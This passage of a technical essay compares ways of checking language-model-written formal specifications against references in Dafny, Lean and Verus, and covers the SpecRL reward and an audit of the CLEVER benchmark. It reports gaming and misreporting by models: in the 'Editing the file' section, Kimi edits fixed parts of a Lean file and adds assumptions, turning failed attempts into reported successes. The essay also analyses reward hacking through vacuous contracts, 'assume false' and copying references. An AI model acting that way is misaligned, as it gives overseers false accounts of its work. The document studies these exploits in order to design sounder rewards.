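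The printed version may be missing a clause. It also looks up cells without requiring the rows to be long enough, which Dafny would reject. But the comparison method could also produce a false pass. Yan and colleagues put the comparison clauses back into the input code and ran Dafny on the result. If the method's body was still there, Dafny could use facts about that particular code's output. The comparison could then succeed because the code meets the reference, no matter how weak the generated contract is. A lemma with no code in it, like `PostconditionSound` above, avoids this risk.

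### Whether the code had to meet the contract

The subset reward needs a verification gate, because without one `ensures false` would earn the reward on every task. Yan and colleagues do not say whether they used one. They describe the three rewards separately and trained one variant with only the syntax and subset rewards.

That variant's output verified less often than the main model's but more often than that of the model trained only by imitation. If `ensures false` had earned the subset reward, training should eventually have pushed the variant towards it, and the pass rate would have collapsed. Either the comparison required the code to verify, or the model never learned to write `ensures false`. Huang and colleagues, who later rebuilt this reward for a comparison, did require verification, and they credit their staged design to Yan and colleagues. The original reward therefore seems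 likely to have had the same requirement, but the original paper does not establish this.

Yan and colleagues call a postcondition novel if it adds something to all the postconditions from 128 attempts by the imitation-trained model. With 128 attempts per program, the main model wrote at least one novel postcondition for about 8% of programs, and the variant without the verification reward did so for more than 17%. Yan and colleagues interpret the higher rate as better exploration. But a postcondition that is false of the code also adds something, so some of the extra novelty may consist of mistakes.

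### What a gated reward still allows

Suppose that there is a gate. Take a fixed program K and an input x that the reference admits. Let Gen(x) be the set of outputs that the generated contract allows on x, and Ref(x) the set that the reference allows. By (1), the generated contract admits x, so the gate requires K's output to be in Gen(x). By (3), everything in Gen(x) is also in Ref(x). Together,

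K(x) ∈ Gen(x) ⊆ Ref(x)

A contract that earns the reward therefore allows at least what the code does and at most what the reference allows. If K terminates, K(x) exists, so Gen(x) cannot be empty, which rules out `ensures false`. The contract `requires false` fails (1). If K has a bug that puts K(x) outside Ref(x), no contract can earn the reward, so the model cannot earn it by writing the bug into the contract.

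Between these two limits, all contracts receive the same reward. Let K be the left-to-right scan for IndexOfMax. On [3,7,7], where K returns 1, a passing contract may allow {1} or {1,2}. On [4,4,4], where K returns 0, it may allow {0}, {0,1}, {0,2} or {0,1,2}. An array with m tied maxima leaves 2^(m−1) choices. Contract C, which requires the first maximum, receives the same reward as the reference. If the task came with Marché's program, a contract that required index 2 on [3,7,7] could also receive that reward.

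The reward encourages the model to include such details, because the model writes the contract without access to the reference. Any clause that is true of the code might be needed to imply the reference, and an extra true clause never makes the contract too weak. The safest policy is therefore to state everything about the code that Dafny can prove and to drop every precondition the code doesn't need. The only risk is that a clause fails to verify.

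In the extreme case, the contract repeats the program by defining a function that performs the same calculation as the method and requiring the method's result to equal the function's. For a correct program, this contract is true and at least as strong as the reference, though Dafny may need help to prove it.

One of the "novel" contracts that Yan and colleagues praise is a partial example of this. A method called `ApplyFading` multiplies each number in a list by either `k` or 4.0, depending on a setting. The trained model added a postcondition with exactly that formula, which the reference had left out. The code alone doesn't show whether someone wanted this formula or the programmer chose 4.0 arbitrarily.

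Tan, who trained models to write code for given contracts, shows why a contract that repeats the calculation is a poor check. One task asks for the area of farmland not taken up by roads. The contract defines a function that computes `a * b - a - b + 1` and requires the result to equal its value. The trained model wrote code that only calls this function. If the formula were wrong, the code would be wrong in the same way and the proof would still succeed.

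The reference is the other limit of the interval, and a weak reference makes the reward easy to earn. If contract A, which accepts any valid index, were the reference for IndexOfMax, a model that wrote A would earn the full reward. Requiring the index of a largest element would earn no more and would be harder to prove, so training would tend to discourage it.

Tan's experiment gives a rough idea of how much weak contracts can inflate a score. In the first run, the average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581, but the outputs Tan inspected included constants and calls to functions that gave away the answer. Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate a wider collection of 2,334 tasks and kept the 1,149 with reasonably faithful and nontrivial contracts. In a new run on these tasks, average reward peaked at 0.247. The tasks and the output format had also changed, so weak contracts explain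 only part of the difference.

### A reward for every wrong output rejected

SpecRL, the training approach from Huang and colleagues, keeps the gate but replaces the reference with tests based on the code. To build the tests, a language model generates inputs, typically five per method, and the method runs on them. The language model then generates about three wrong outputs for each input. The model in training is not given these tests, and its contract should reject each pair of an input and a wrong output.

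For example, a method that returns the largest element of an array returns 5 on [3,1,4,1,5]. Three tests pair this array with wrong results: 14 (the sum of its elements), 100 and 3. A fourth pairs the empty array with 99, although the method returns −1 there. A contract that excludes empty arrays and requires only that the result be no smaller than any element rejects only the pair with 3. If the contract also requires the result to be an element of the array, it rejects the first three pairs.

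The reward has four stages, and a contract must pass each stage to reach the next:

| Stage | Reward |
|---|---|
| The output contains a Dafny program | 0.05 |
| The program compiles | 0.15 |
| Dafny proves that the code meets the contract | 0.30 |
| The contract rejects the wrong outputs | 0.50 × the fraction rejected |

Huang and colleagues also set the whole reward to zero if the model changes the method body or adds an `assume` statement. Such a statement tells Dafny to accept a claim without proof, so `assume false` would make any contract verify. Vacuous annotations such as `ensures true` and `requires false` also earn zero. Without this rule, they would pass the first three stages and earn 0.50, even though neither rejects any wrong output. A serious attempt that compiles but fails verification earns only 0.20, so the model could settle on empty contracts early in training and take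 a long time to abandon them.

How well this last rule works depends on what it recognises. If it banned only those exact phrases, `ensures 500 <= 5000` would still get a reward of 0.50. The final stage rewards the model for doing better, but only once the model can write informative contracts that verify.

### The comparison with one-way strength

Huang and colleagues compared SpecRL with a gated version of the reward from Yan and colleagues. The first three stages were the same. In the fourth, a contract earned the full 0.50 if Dafny proved it at least as strong as the reference, and nothing otherwise. Both methods started from the same imitation-trained models and used the same 4,389 training programs. The evaluation used 232 longer programs from a different collection, with 2,913 tests in all. With one attempt per program, the results were:

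| Model size | Tests rejected: imitation only | Tests rejected: one-way reward | Tests rejected: SpecRL | As strong as the reference: imitation only | As strong: one-way reward | As strong: SpecRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 16.73% | 16.96% | 18.99% | 0.00% | 0.16% | 0.22% |
| 1.5B | 17.80% | 19.51% | 22.24% | 0.11% | 0.43% | 0.59% |
| 3B | 17.14% | 17.82% | 22.69% | 2.32% | 2.59% | 3.45% |
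| 7B | 18.15% | 17.58% | 24.30% | 2.93% | 3.02% | 5.87% |

The first comparison favours SpecRL because SpecRL trains the model to reject wrong outputs. The last three columns are stronger evidence, because SpecRL also did better at every size on the criterion that the other method was trained on. One likely reason is that few contracts met this all-or-nothing criterion, so most attempts on a task received the same fourth-stage reward and gave the model nothing to learn from. SpecRL increases the reward for each additional wrong output that a contract rejects.

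The rejection rates include false contracts, meaning ones that the code does not meet. A false contract can reject wrong outputs simply because it rejects nearly everything. At 7B, SpecRL's contracts verified on only 10.40% of attempts but rejected 24.30% of the tests. However, SpecRL also verified more often than the one-way reward, which reached about 7.8%, so its advantage does not come only from false contracts.

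The gap was smaller on 107 programs from DafnyBench, where the 7B model trained with SpecRL rejected 16.54% of the tests and the one trained with the one-way reward rejected 14.67%.

### The `findItem` search

The method `findItem` from the study shows how a model can stop learning after it passes a weak reference. The method searches a list for an item with a given name and returns true or false in `found`. The reference requires only that if `found` is true, some item has that name, so a program that always returns false meets it.

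Huang and colleagues made eight tests by reversing the method's answers. In two tests, no item matches and the wrong answer is `true`. In the other six, an item matches and the wrong answer is `false`. The match is at the start of the list in three of those six and later in the other three.

| Contract | Condition on `found` | Tests rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | If it is true, some item matches | 2 of 8 |
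| One-way reward | The same, and it must be true if the first item matches | 5 of 8 |
| SpecRL | It is true exactly when some item matches | 8 of 8 |

The second contract is stronger than the reference, so it earns the full one-way reward, even though it still allows the method to miss any match after the first item. The model added the extra clause only by chance, because the reference alone would have earned the same reward. Under SpecRL's reward, the second contract loses credit for three tests, and the model can gain more by covering the whole list.

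The one-way reward is the same throughout the interval above, between the code and the reference, while SpecRL gives higher rewards to contracts closer to the code. Favouring those contracts is right for `findItem`, because there is only one correct answer for each list and name. For IndexOfMax, it leads towards contract C and the tie-breaking rule of whichever program came with the task. A contract with a perfect score can also still allow a wrong output that isn't among the eight tested.

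### Training without the gate

Huang and colleagues also trained a 1.5B model without the verification stage. Its contracts rejected 29.42% of the tests, compared with 22.24% under the full reward. But they verified less often than the imitation-trained model's contracts, which verified 1.72% of the time. The rate under the full reward was 4.42%.

Without the gate, a contract earns the same credit for rejecting a wrong output whether or not it also rejects the right one. The most extreme case is `ensures false`, which rejects every test. The model did not resort to this, or its rejection rate would have been much higher, but it did learn to make claims that Dafny could not prove.

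Removing the tests and keeping the gate had the opposite effect. The rejection rate fell to 19.11% because the reward no longer distinguished strong contracts from weak ones that verified.

### Partial credit for hardware assertions

Some tasks have no program for a gate to check. Zou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Weighted On-Policy Distillation*, trained a model to turn English requirements into assertions, which are short formal statements about how a chip must behave. Their checker compares each assertion with a reference in both directions. An equivalent assertion scores 1.0, a weaker one 0.6 and a stronger one 0.4.

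These scores would be easy to exploit if used directly as a reward. An assertion that is always true is weaker than any reference that is not itself always true, so it would earn 0.6 even if the model ignored the requirement. An assertion that is always false would earn 0.4. When Zou and colleagues tried reinforcement learning with this kind of reward, the share of assertions that their checker found fully equivalent stayed at 29.9%. On the same benchmark, the share that a commercial checker found correct rose from 70.9% to 74.7%.

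Using the scores to select and weight training examples worked better. A larger model, given the reference, predicted how to continue from each partial answer. The smaller model learned from those predictions, so it was not rewarded directly for a weak assertion. This reached 78.8% on the commercial checker. Keeping only fully equivalent answers reached 78.5% when the smaller model wrote eight answers per task, but 71.5% when it wrote one, because too few answers were left to train on. Partial credit seems to help here mainly by supplying more examples, and sampling more answers helps nearly as much.

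### When the contract is fixed

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, avoid comparing contracts logically. Their models receive a contract and write only the code and its proof. An audit requires the model to return the contract exactly as it was, and penalises any clause that the model weakens, strengthens, adds or drops. This check is simple and hard to cheat, but it would be too strict for a model that writes its own contract, because it would reject harmless rewording.

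Ma and colleagues do reward one-way strength in the proof. In one of their tasks, the model must supply the missing loop invariants and other annotations for correct code. They insert each annotation from a reference proof into the model's program as a hidden assertion and check whether the model's own annotations are strong enough to prove it. The invariant `true` always holds, but it proves nothing and earns no credit. The invariant `false` would prove every assertion in the loop, but it does not hold when the loop starts, so the program fails verification and loses the large bonus for a complete proof.

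An invariant that is stronger than the one in the reference specification does no harm if it is true. Callers rely only on the contract, so an invariant can describe the program in as much detail as the proof needs. A contract with the same detail would require every later version of the program to behave the same way.

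## What requiring equivalence rules out and what gaming it leaves

A specification with `ensures false` passes the one-way soundness check against every reference, and one with `requires false` and `ensures true` passes the one-way completeness check against every reference. No single specification passes against every reference when the check requires all four implications.

Suppose one contract G is equivalent to two references, R1 and R2. By (1) and (2), G admits the same inputs as R1 and the same inputs as R2, so R1 and R2 admit the same inputs. By (3) and (4), G allows the same outputs as each reference on each of those inputs, so R1 and R2 are equivalent. A fixed answer can therefore pass on two tasks only if their references are equivalent, so to earn credit across a varied set of tasks, a model has to work out what each reference requires.

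Hedging fails for the same reason. Suppose the description of IndexOfMax could mean either any index of the largest value or the first one. Under one-way strength, a model should write contract C, which requires the first index and is sound against both readings. It could also join every possible reading with "and", even if no program could satisfy the result. Under completeness alone, it could join them with "or". Under equivalence, it has to pick one reading, and it passes only if the reference specification uses the same one.

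Requiring equivalence also rules out all but one of the 2^(m−1) sets of outputs that a gated one-way reward accepts on an array with m tied maxima. An equivalence check does not need the special rule against empty contracts that Huang and colleagues added to SpecRL, as long as the references themselves are not empty.

These guarantees hold only if the check covers preconditions as well as postconditions. *Beyond Type-checking* (Nair, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a handwritten specification whose postcondition accepts every correct output and rejects every wrong one in the tests, but whose precondition excludes every input the task requires.

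### How many stronger contracts equivalence rejects

Requiring equivalence rules out contract C, even though every program that meets C is correct. Zaremski and Wing expected this problem in 1997, when they wrote that engineers would rarely want two components to match exactly.

In *VerusEval*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had language models write contracts and proofs for 762 Rust tasks, each with a reference, and kept the results that the verifier Verus accepted. Of the 7,074 that they could compare with a reference, Verus proved 69.4% sound but only 46.8% equivalent. Requiring equivalence would therefore exclude about a third of the contracts that pass a check for one-way strength.

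That third is a mixture. Some of the 1,599 contracts are probably like C and include a detail of the code that nobody asked for. Others are better than their references. Some may be equivalent after all, because a failed proof attempt does not show that the two contracts differ.

### Two ways to state equivalence

Zaremski and Wing define two kinds of exact match, and they can disagree about the same contract. The exact pre/post match compares the contracts clause by clause:

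(P_ref ⇔ P_gen) ∧ (Q_ref ⇔ Q_gen)

The exact predicate match first turns each contract into one statement, "if the precondition holds, the postcondition holds", and then compares the two statements:

(P_ref ⇒ Q_ref) ⇔ (P_gen ⇒ Q_gen)

Any pair of contracts that passes the clause-by-clause test also passes the combined one. The reverse fails when a model moves a condition from the precondition into the postcondition:

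```
method IndexOfMax(a: array<int>) returns (i: int)   // contract F
  ensures a.Length > 0 ==>
    0 <= i < a.Length &&
    forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] <= a[i]
```

Contract F admits every array. On a non-empty array it requires what the reference requires, and on the empty array it allows any output.

F fails on both clauses when they are compared with the reference's separately. It has no precondition, so it accepts the empty array, which the reference's precondition excludes. On that array, F's postcondition allows every output, while the reference's allows none. But F passes the combined test. Its combined statement is just its postcondition, which is the same as the reference's combined statement: if the array is not empty, `i` is the index of a largest element.

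The right verdict depends on whether a program may fail to return. F requires a program to return some integer on the empty array, while the reference allows it to crash. Checking the four implications accounts for this difference and rejects F, because (2) fails. In Lean, an ordinary function must return a value for every input, so the same functions meet both contracts and the combined test gives the right answer.

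The combined test can't miss much else. Suppose the generated contract admits an input that the reference excludes. The reference's combined statement is then true for every output on that input. To pass the test, the generated statement must be too, so the generated postcondition must allow every output. The same holds with the roles reversed. If two contracts pass, their preconditions can therefore differ only on inputs where the contract that admits the input allows every output. Contract E, which requires a valid index into the empty array, fails both tests.

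The four implications fall between the two tests, because they compare the preconditions directly but compare the postconditions only on the reference's inputs:

| Contract | Clause by clause | Four implications | Combined statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reference's precondition with F's postcondition | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| Contract F | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| Contract C | rejects | rejects | rejects |
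| Contract E | rejects | rejects | rejects |

Liu and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues in VerusEval, compare specifications clause by clause. Wang and colleagues know that this method rejects some contracts that differ from the reference only on inputs that don't matter, but they chose it because a failed check then points to a single clause, whereas a guard mixes the precondition into the comparison of the postconditions. CLEVER, the Lean benchmark, uses the combined form because each of its specifications is a single statement.

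### CLEVER in 2025

Thakur and colleagues designed CLEVER to require full equivalence. A model read an English description and wrote a specification without seeing the reference. It then had to prove the two specifications equivalent, write a program, and prove that the program met the reference. It had 600 seconds for all four steps, and Lean had to accept both proofs.

The references took an average of 25 minutes each to write and another 15 to review. Thakur and colleagues wrote them as logical conditions that Lean cannot run directly, so that a model could not copy a program from them. For example, the reference for the task of adding x and y requires the result minus x minus y to be zero.

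That addition task was the only one of the 161 that any system completed. Depending on the system, between 71% and 87% of the generated specifications compiled, but no system proved more than three of them equivalent to the reference. No system proved more than 14 programs correct. These scores mostly measured how well the models of the time could write proofs. A model that wrote a good specification but could not prove the equivalence in time scored the same as one that wrote an incorrect specification.

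### The 2026 audit

Proofs were no longer the main obstacle by the time Sosso and colleagues audited CLEVER. They ran Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 as agents that could edit files and use Lean as they worked. An agent that failed to prove an equivalence had to report whether it had simply failed, one of the specifications was wrong, or both were reasonable readings of the description. It had to give an argument for either of the last two.

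In its first run, Claude proved 59 of the 161 equivalences and ran out of time on only four. It attributed 66 of the other failures to the reference specification, nine to its own specification, and one to both. In the remaining 22 cases, it judged that the two specifications were both defensible readings of the same text.

After two more runs with different prompts and a manual inspection of Claude's work, Sosso and colleagues classified each entry. They counted one entry with a faulty helper function in addition to the 80 with faulty references, leaving 80 sound entries. Claude matched the reference on 65 of these, produced only other defensible readings on 13, and produced no valid specification on two. The CLEVER team reviewed and accepted all the findings about the benchmark.

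This table counts the entries on which each system succeeded in at least one run. Claude had one more prompt than the others.

| System | Specification judged valid | Proved equivalent | Proved equivalent, sound entries only | Equivalence and program both proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 159 of 161 (98.8%) | 67 of 161 | 65 of 80 | 59 of 161 |
| GPT-5.4 | 150 of 161 (93.2%) | 60 of 161 | 58 of 80 | 56 of 161 |
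| Kimi K2.5 | 140 of 161 (87.0%) | 46 of 161 | 44 of 80 | 35 of 161 |

The last column is CLEVER's own measure of success, on which the best score in 2025 was one.

The 98.8% is probably too high, because the agents judged their own specifications and a few of the judgements look generous, even though Sosso and colleagues inspected Claude's. Entry 32 asks for a rational root of a polynomial. The reference requires only that the polynomial's value there be within a millionth of zero. All the generated specifications required exactly zero, which seems a fair reading of "root", but no program can meet them because some polynomials, such as x³ + 2, have no rational root. The equivalence check correctly rejected the model's answer. A check that required it only to be at least as strong as the reference would have passed it, since an exact root is also an approximate one.

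The references are still mostly at fault. Nair and colleagues found one of the faulty references, for the area of a triangle with base a and height h, when they tested GPT-5.6 on the same benchmark. Its author left out a pair of parentheses, so the whole requirement applies only when a is zero. With a base of 2 and a height of 3, the reference accepts an area of 999. GPT-5.6 correctly required an area of ah/2 for any nonnegative base and height.

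That answer would also fail a check that required implication in only one direction. When a is zero, the reference requires an area of zero even if the height is negative, but GPT-5.6's specification sets no requirement for negative heights. Each specification therefore allows something that the other forbids.

Of the 80 faulty references, 48 contain a slip in translating a sensible idea into Lean, including 12 with missing parentheses. In 21 others, the author misread the task or used the wrong formula.

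### Defensible readings

The 13 entries with a sound reference and no match from Claude are harder to repair because nobody made a mistake. Entry 30 asks for the positive numbers in a list. The reference allows them in any order, but the generated specifications require the original order. Entry 0 asks whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. For lists with fewer than two numbers, the reference accepts either answer, but the generated specifications require "false".

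Sosso and colleagues assigned 142 causes to the mismatches across all of Claude's runs. About half (73) concerned the edges of the input domain, such as empty lists or negative numbers. Another 37 concerned the form of the output, such as its order, and only ten involved a different interpretation of the task.

The models also leaned in different directions. These are the counts from the first run, in which each model had only the description:

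| System | Proved equivalent | Mismatch: stronger than the reference | Mismatch: weaker than the reference | Total if stronger ones also passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59 | 15 | 1 | 74 |
| GPT-5.4 | 49 | 4 | 12 | 53 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 34 | 22 | 7 | 56 |

Under equivalence, GPT-5.4 is well ahead of Kimi. If stronger specifications also passed, Kimi would be slightly ahead. The last column is only a rough guide, because it relies on a model's diagnosis of which specification was stronger, and some of the mismatches involve references that turned out to be faulty. GPT-5.4 also tended to classify a reference as wrong where the other models reported two fair readings, which lowers its count of mismatches. Still, the choice of check affects how models compare, because requiring equivalence favours those that prefer the same level of detail as the reference author.

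### Reproducing a reference's mistakes

An equivalence check accepts a wrong specification if the reference is wrong in the same way. This happened seven times in the audit. Three specifications contained the same mistake as the reference, two relied on the same faulty helper function, and two (entries 67 and 160) passed only because no program could satisfy either the specification or the reference.

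One of the shared mistakes was in entry 95, which asks whether the keys of a dictionary are all lower case or all upper case. The reference counts a key made of digits as both, and so did GPT-5.4's specification. GPT-5.4 identified the problem when a later prompt included test cases. The fault in the helper function was shared for a different reason. CLEVER gives the model the helper functions that the reference uses, so a specification built on them has the same faults even though the model hasn't seen the reference.

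Similarly, in VerusEval, Verus proved 17 empty contracts fully equivalent to their references because the references were empty in the same way. A contract is empty if its precondition is never true or its postcondition is always true.

None of this was gaming, because the models were not being trained on any reward. But training that rewarded equivalence would reward exactly these contracts. The clearest example in VerusEval is `min_array`, where the function returns the smallest element of an array. Its reference omits the requirement that the result be an element of the array. Five models together produced 11 contracts that Verus accepted, and all 11 fail equivalence because they include the requirement. In training, those 11 would get no reward, and a model that left the requirement out would get the full reward.

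The same would happen with `findItem`, the search whose reference never requires the answer "true". The correct contract is stronger than that reference, so requiring equivalence would reject it, while requiring only one-way strength would allow it.

How much a model would learn to copy the faults in such references depends on whether it can predict them. About 9% of CLEVER's references confuse "and" with "implies". If nothing in a task's description reveals which references have the fault, a model does best by always writing the correct form and losing the reward on the faulty 9%. The faults then add noise to training but do not teach the model to copy them. A fault that appears in most tasks of a recognisable kind is worse, because the model can learn when to reproduce it. For example, if one author always forgets the empty list, a model trained on that author's references would be rewarded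 for leaving it out too.

### Learning the author's habits

The same incentive applies to choices that aren't mistakes. The description of entry 30 leaves open whether order matters, so the best strategy under an equivalence reward is to guess what the author would have written. With enough examples, a model could learn that this author usually ignores order and leaves short lists unconstrained. Its score would rise without it getting any better at understanding what a user wants, and the habits could be wrong for the next user.

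This is a prediction, because none of these studies trained a model this way. The nearest evidence comes from Sosso and colleagues, who tried to bring the specifications closer to the references through prompting. They had a fresh copy of Claude study the results of Claude's first run and draft guidelines on matters such as edge cases and the structure of a specification. They then edited the guidelines and gave them to all three systems, along with example inputs and outputs.

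With the guidelines, GPT-5.4 rose from 49 proved equivalences to 56 and Kimi from 34 to 42, but Claude fell from 59 to 56. Claude's own mistakes dropped from ten to two, while its mismatches rose from 22 to 31. A page of advice was evidently not enough to teach it the authors' habits. Thousands of rewarded attempts might teach it those habits, because each reward carries information about what the author wrote.

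A model can also find the reference author's reading by trying many. Sosso and colleagues asked Claude for up to four specifications on each of the 105 entries where the guided run had not succeeded. Only 15 of the resulting 290 specifications matched the reference, and they covered 11 entries. However, only 24 of the 105 entries were sound, and Claude matched the reference on nine of those. A benchmark that accepts the best of several submissions would therefore reward a model for hedging across possible readings, which a single submission prevents.

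### Copying the reference

Every reference is equivalent to itself, so a model that can see the reference can copy it and pass. CLEVER hides the reference while the model writes its specification and reveals it only for the proof. If the model could revise its specification after seeing the reference, it could replace a hard proof with a trivial one.

The model may be able to pass the equivalence check without even reading the reference specification. If the file to be checked defines the reference above the generated specification, under a name the model knows, the model can write one line that refers to it. Compiling the generated specification first in a separate file, without the reference, prevents this.

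None of these studies reports a model copying a reference specification. Tan did observe similar behavior in code, where a model in training earned full reward by calling a function that the given contract had exposed. A model trained on equivalence would probably copy the reference specification if it could.

Models can also copy references from memory. CLEVER has been public since February 2025, so later models may have trained on its references. Sosso and colleagues argue that this did not drive their results, because a model that had memorized the references would have matched far more of them, including the faulty ones. They also tested GPT-5.1, whose stated training cutoff is September 2024, on 16 entries. It flagged the reference as faulty in seven of the nine faulty entries and in none of the others. This is good evidence that the faults are real, but weaker evidence about the matches,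 some of which memorization could have helped produce.

### Editing the file

In early runs, Kimi often changed parts of the Lean file it was not supposed to touch. It sometimes added an assumption to the theorem it had to prove or rewrote a specification that was meant to stay fixed. Some of these edits turned failed attempts into reported successes. This is the only clear case of cheating in the audit, but the audit has no record of anyone training Kimi against this benchmark, and the edits may have been clumsy attempts to make progress.

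Sosso and colleagues responded with an automatic check. After each attempt, it compared the fixed parts with the originals, restored them if they had changed, and looked for new axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Kimi then had up to three chances to continue honestly. CLEVER's own evaluation uses a simpler defence, copying only the model's sections into a fresh file.

Any check that relies on proofs written by the model needs this protection. Even with it, the model can still choose how to word its contract. It can add `ensures 500 <= 5000` to a correct contract, for example. The clause is always true, so the contract remains equivalent to the reference, but a person has more to read.

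### Repairing the references

Sosso and colleagues propose keeping the comparison and improving its inputs. Apart from their two repairs for impossible specifications, the proposals concern the reference specifications and the descriptions.

For faulty references, they suggest testing and a review by an AI agent before a benchmark is released. Testing alone would not be enough. Sosso and colleagues report that property-based tests by Feng, Kafle and colleagues (2026) flagged only 18 of CLEVER's entries, most of them for weak postconditions.

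Proving programs correct also misses some faults in reference specifications. Claude blamed the reference on 79 entries when comparing specifications, but on only 44 when trying to prove a program against it. On 34 entries with a faulty reference, it wrote a program that provably met that reference. A comparison between such a reference and a sensible specification fails at once.

Wang and colleagues use this to find references worth reviewing. One signal they look for is several models independently writing contracts stronger than the reference. Using this and four other signals, they picked out 61 of the 762 references, and reviewers found likely defects in 36. The most common defect was a missing guarantee, found in 20 cases. When Wang and colleagues added the missing guarantee to `min_array`, 10 of the 11 contracts became equivalent to the reference. The last failed only because the comparison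 had no guard and so tested the postconditions on the empty array.

Their reviewers, however, compared each reference with its program, not with what a user wanted. By that standard, the reference for IndexOfMax might look defective, because the left-to-right scan always returns the first index of the maximum and the reference omits this guarantee. Agreement between models is a good reason to look at a reference again, but models can agree because of a shared tendency just as easily as because they have found a real problem. Wang and colleagues recommend adding a guarantee only if the task requires it.

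When a description allows more than one defensible reading, the description should be improved. Sosso and colleagues suggest fixing details such as the types in advance, or having a language model list the possible readings and revising the text until only one is left. For IndexOfMax, adding one sentence would be enough: "If the largest value occurs more than once, any of its positions is acceptable." Contract C would then contradict the description, so rejecting it would no longer penalise a reasonable guess.

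### The case for keeping equivalence

With sound references, the check already works fairly well. Claude matched 65 of 80, and the three systems together matched 68. Any specification that passed against a sound reference is correct, because it means the same thing as the reference. Of the 173 results in the table above that count as proved equivalent across the three systems, only six involve a faulty entry. The check's errors are overwhelmingly rejections of good specifications, and better references and descriptions would remove many of them.

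Cost is a smaller objection than it used to be. Claude's proof attempts in the audit cost an average of $2.26 each. At that price, comparing four contracts for each of 4,500 programs, the size of Yan and colleagues' training set, would cost about $41,000 per pass. Later provers have reached six cents per task, which would lower the total to about $1,100, assuming that equivalence proofs are no harder than the proofs about code on which that figure is based.

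A more lenient scheme would give partial credit to contracts, such as C, that are sound but not complete. But `ensures false` would then get partial credit on every task unless the scheme also required a witness program that satisfies the contract. Even with that requirement, a model unsure which reading the author intended could get partial credit by choosing the strongest reading that a program can satisfy.

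Protecting good contracts from bad references does not require partial credit. The checker can give full credit only for equivalence, and set aside any contract that it proves sound, implementable and incomplete. A person can then decide whether the contract adds an unwanted detail, as C does, or a guarantee that the reference should have had, as the 11 contracts for `min_array` do.
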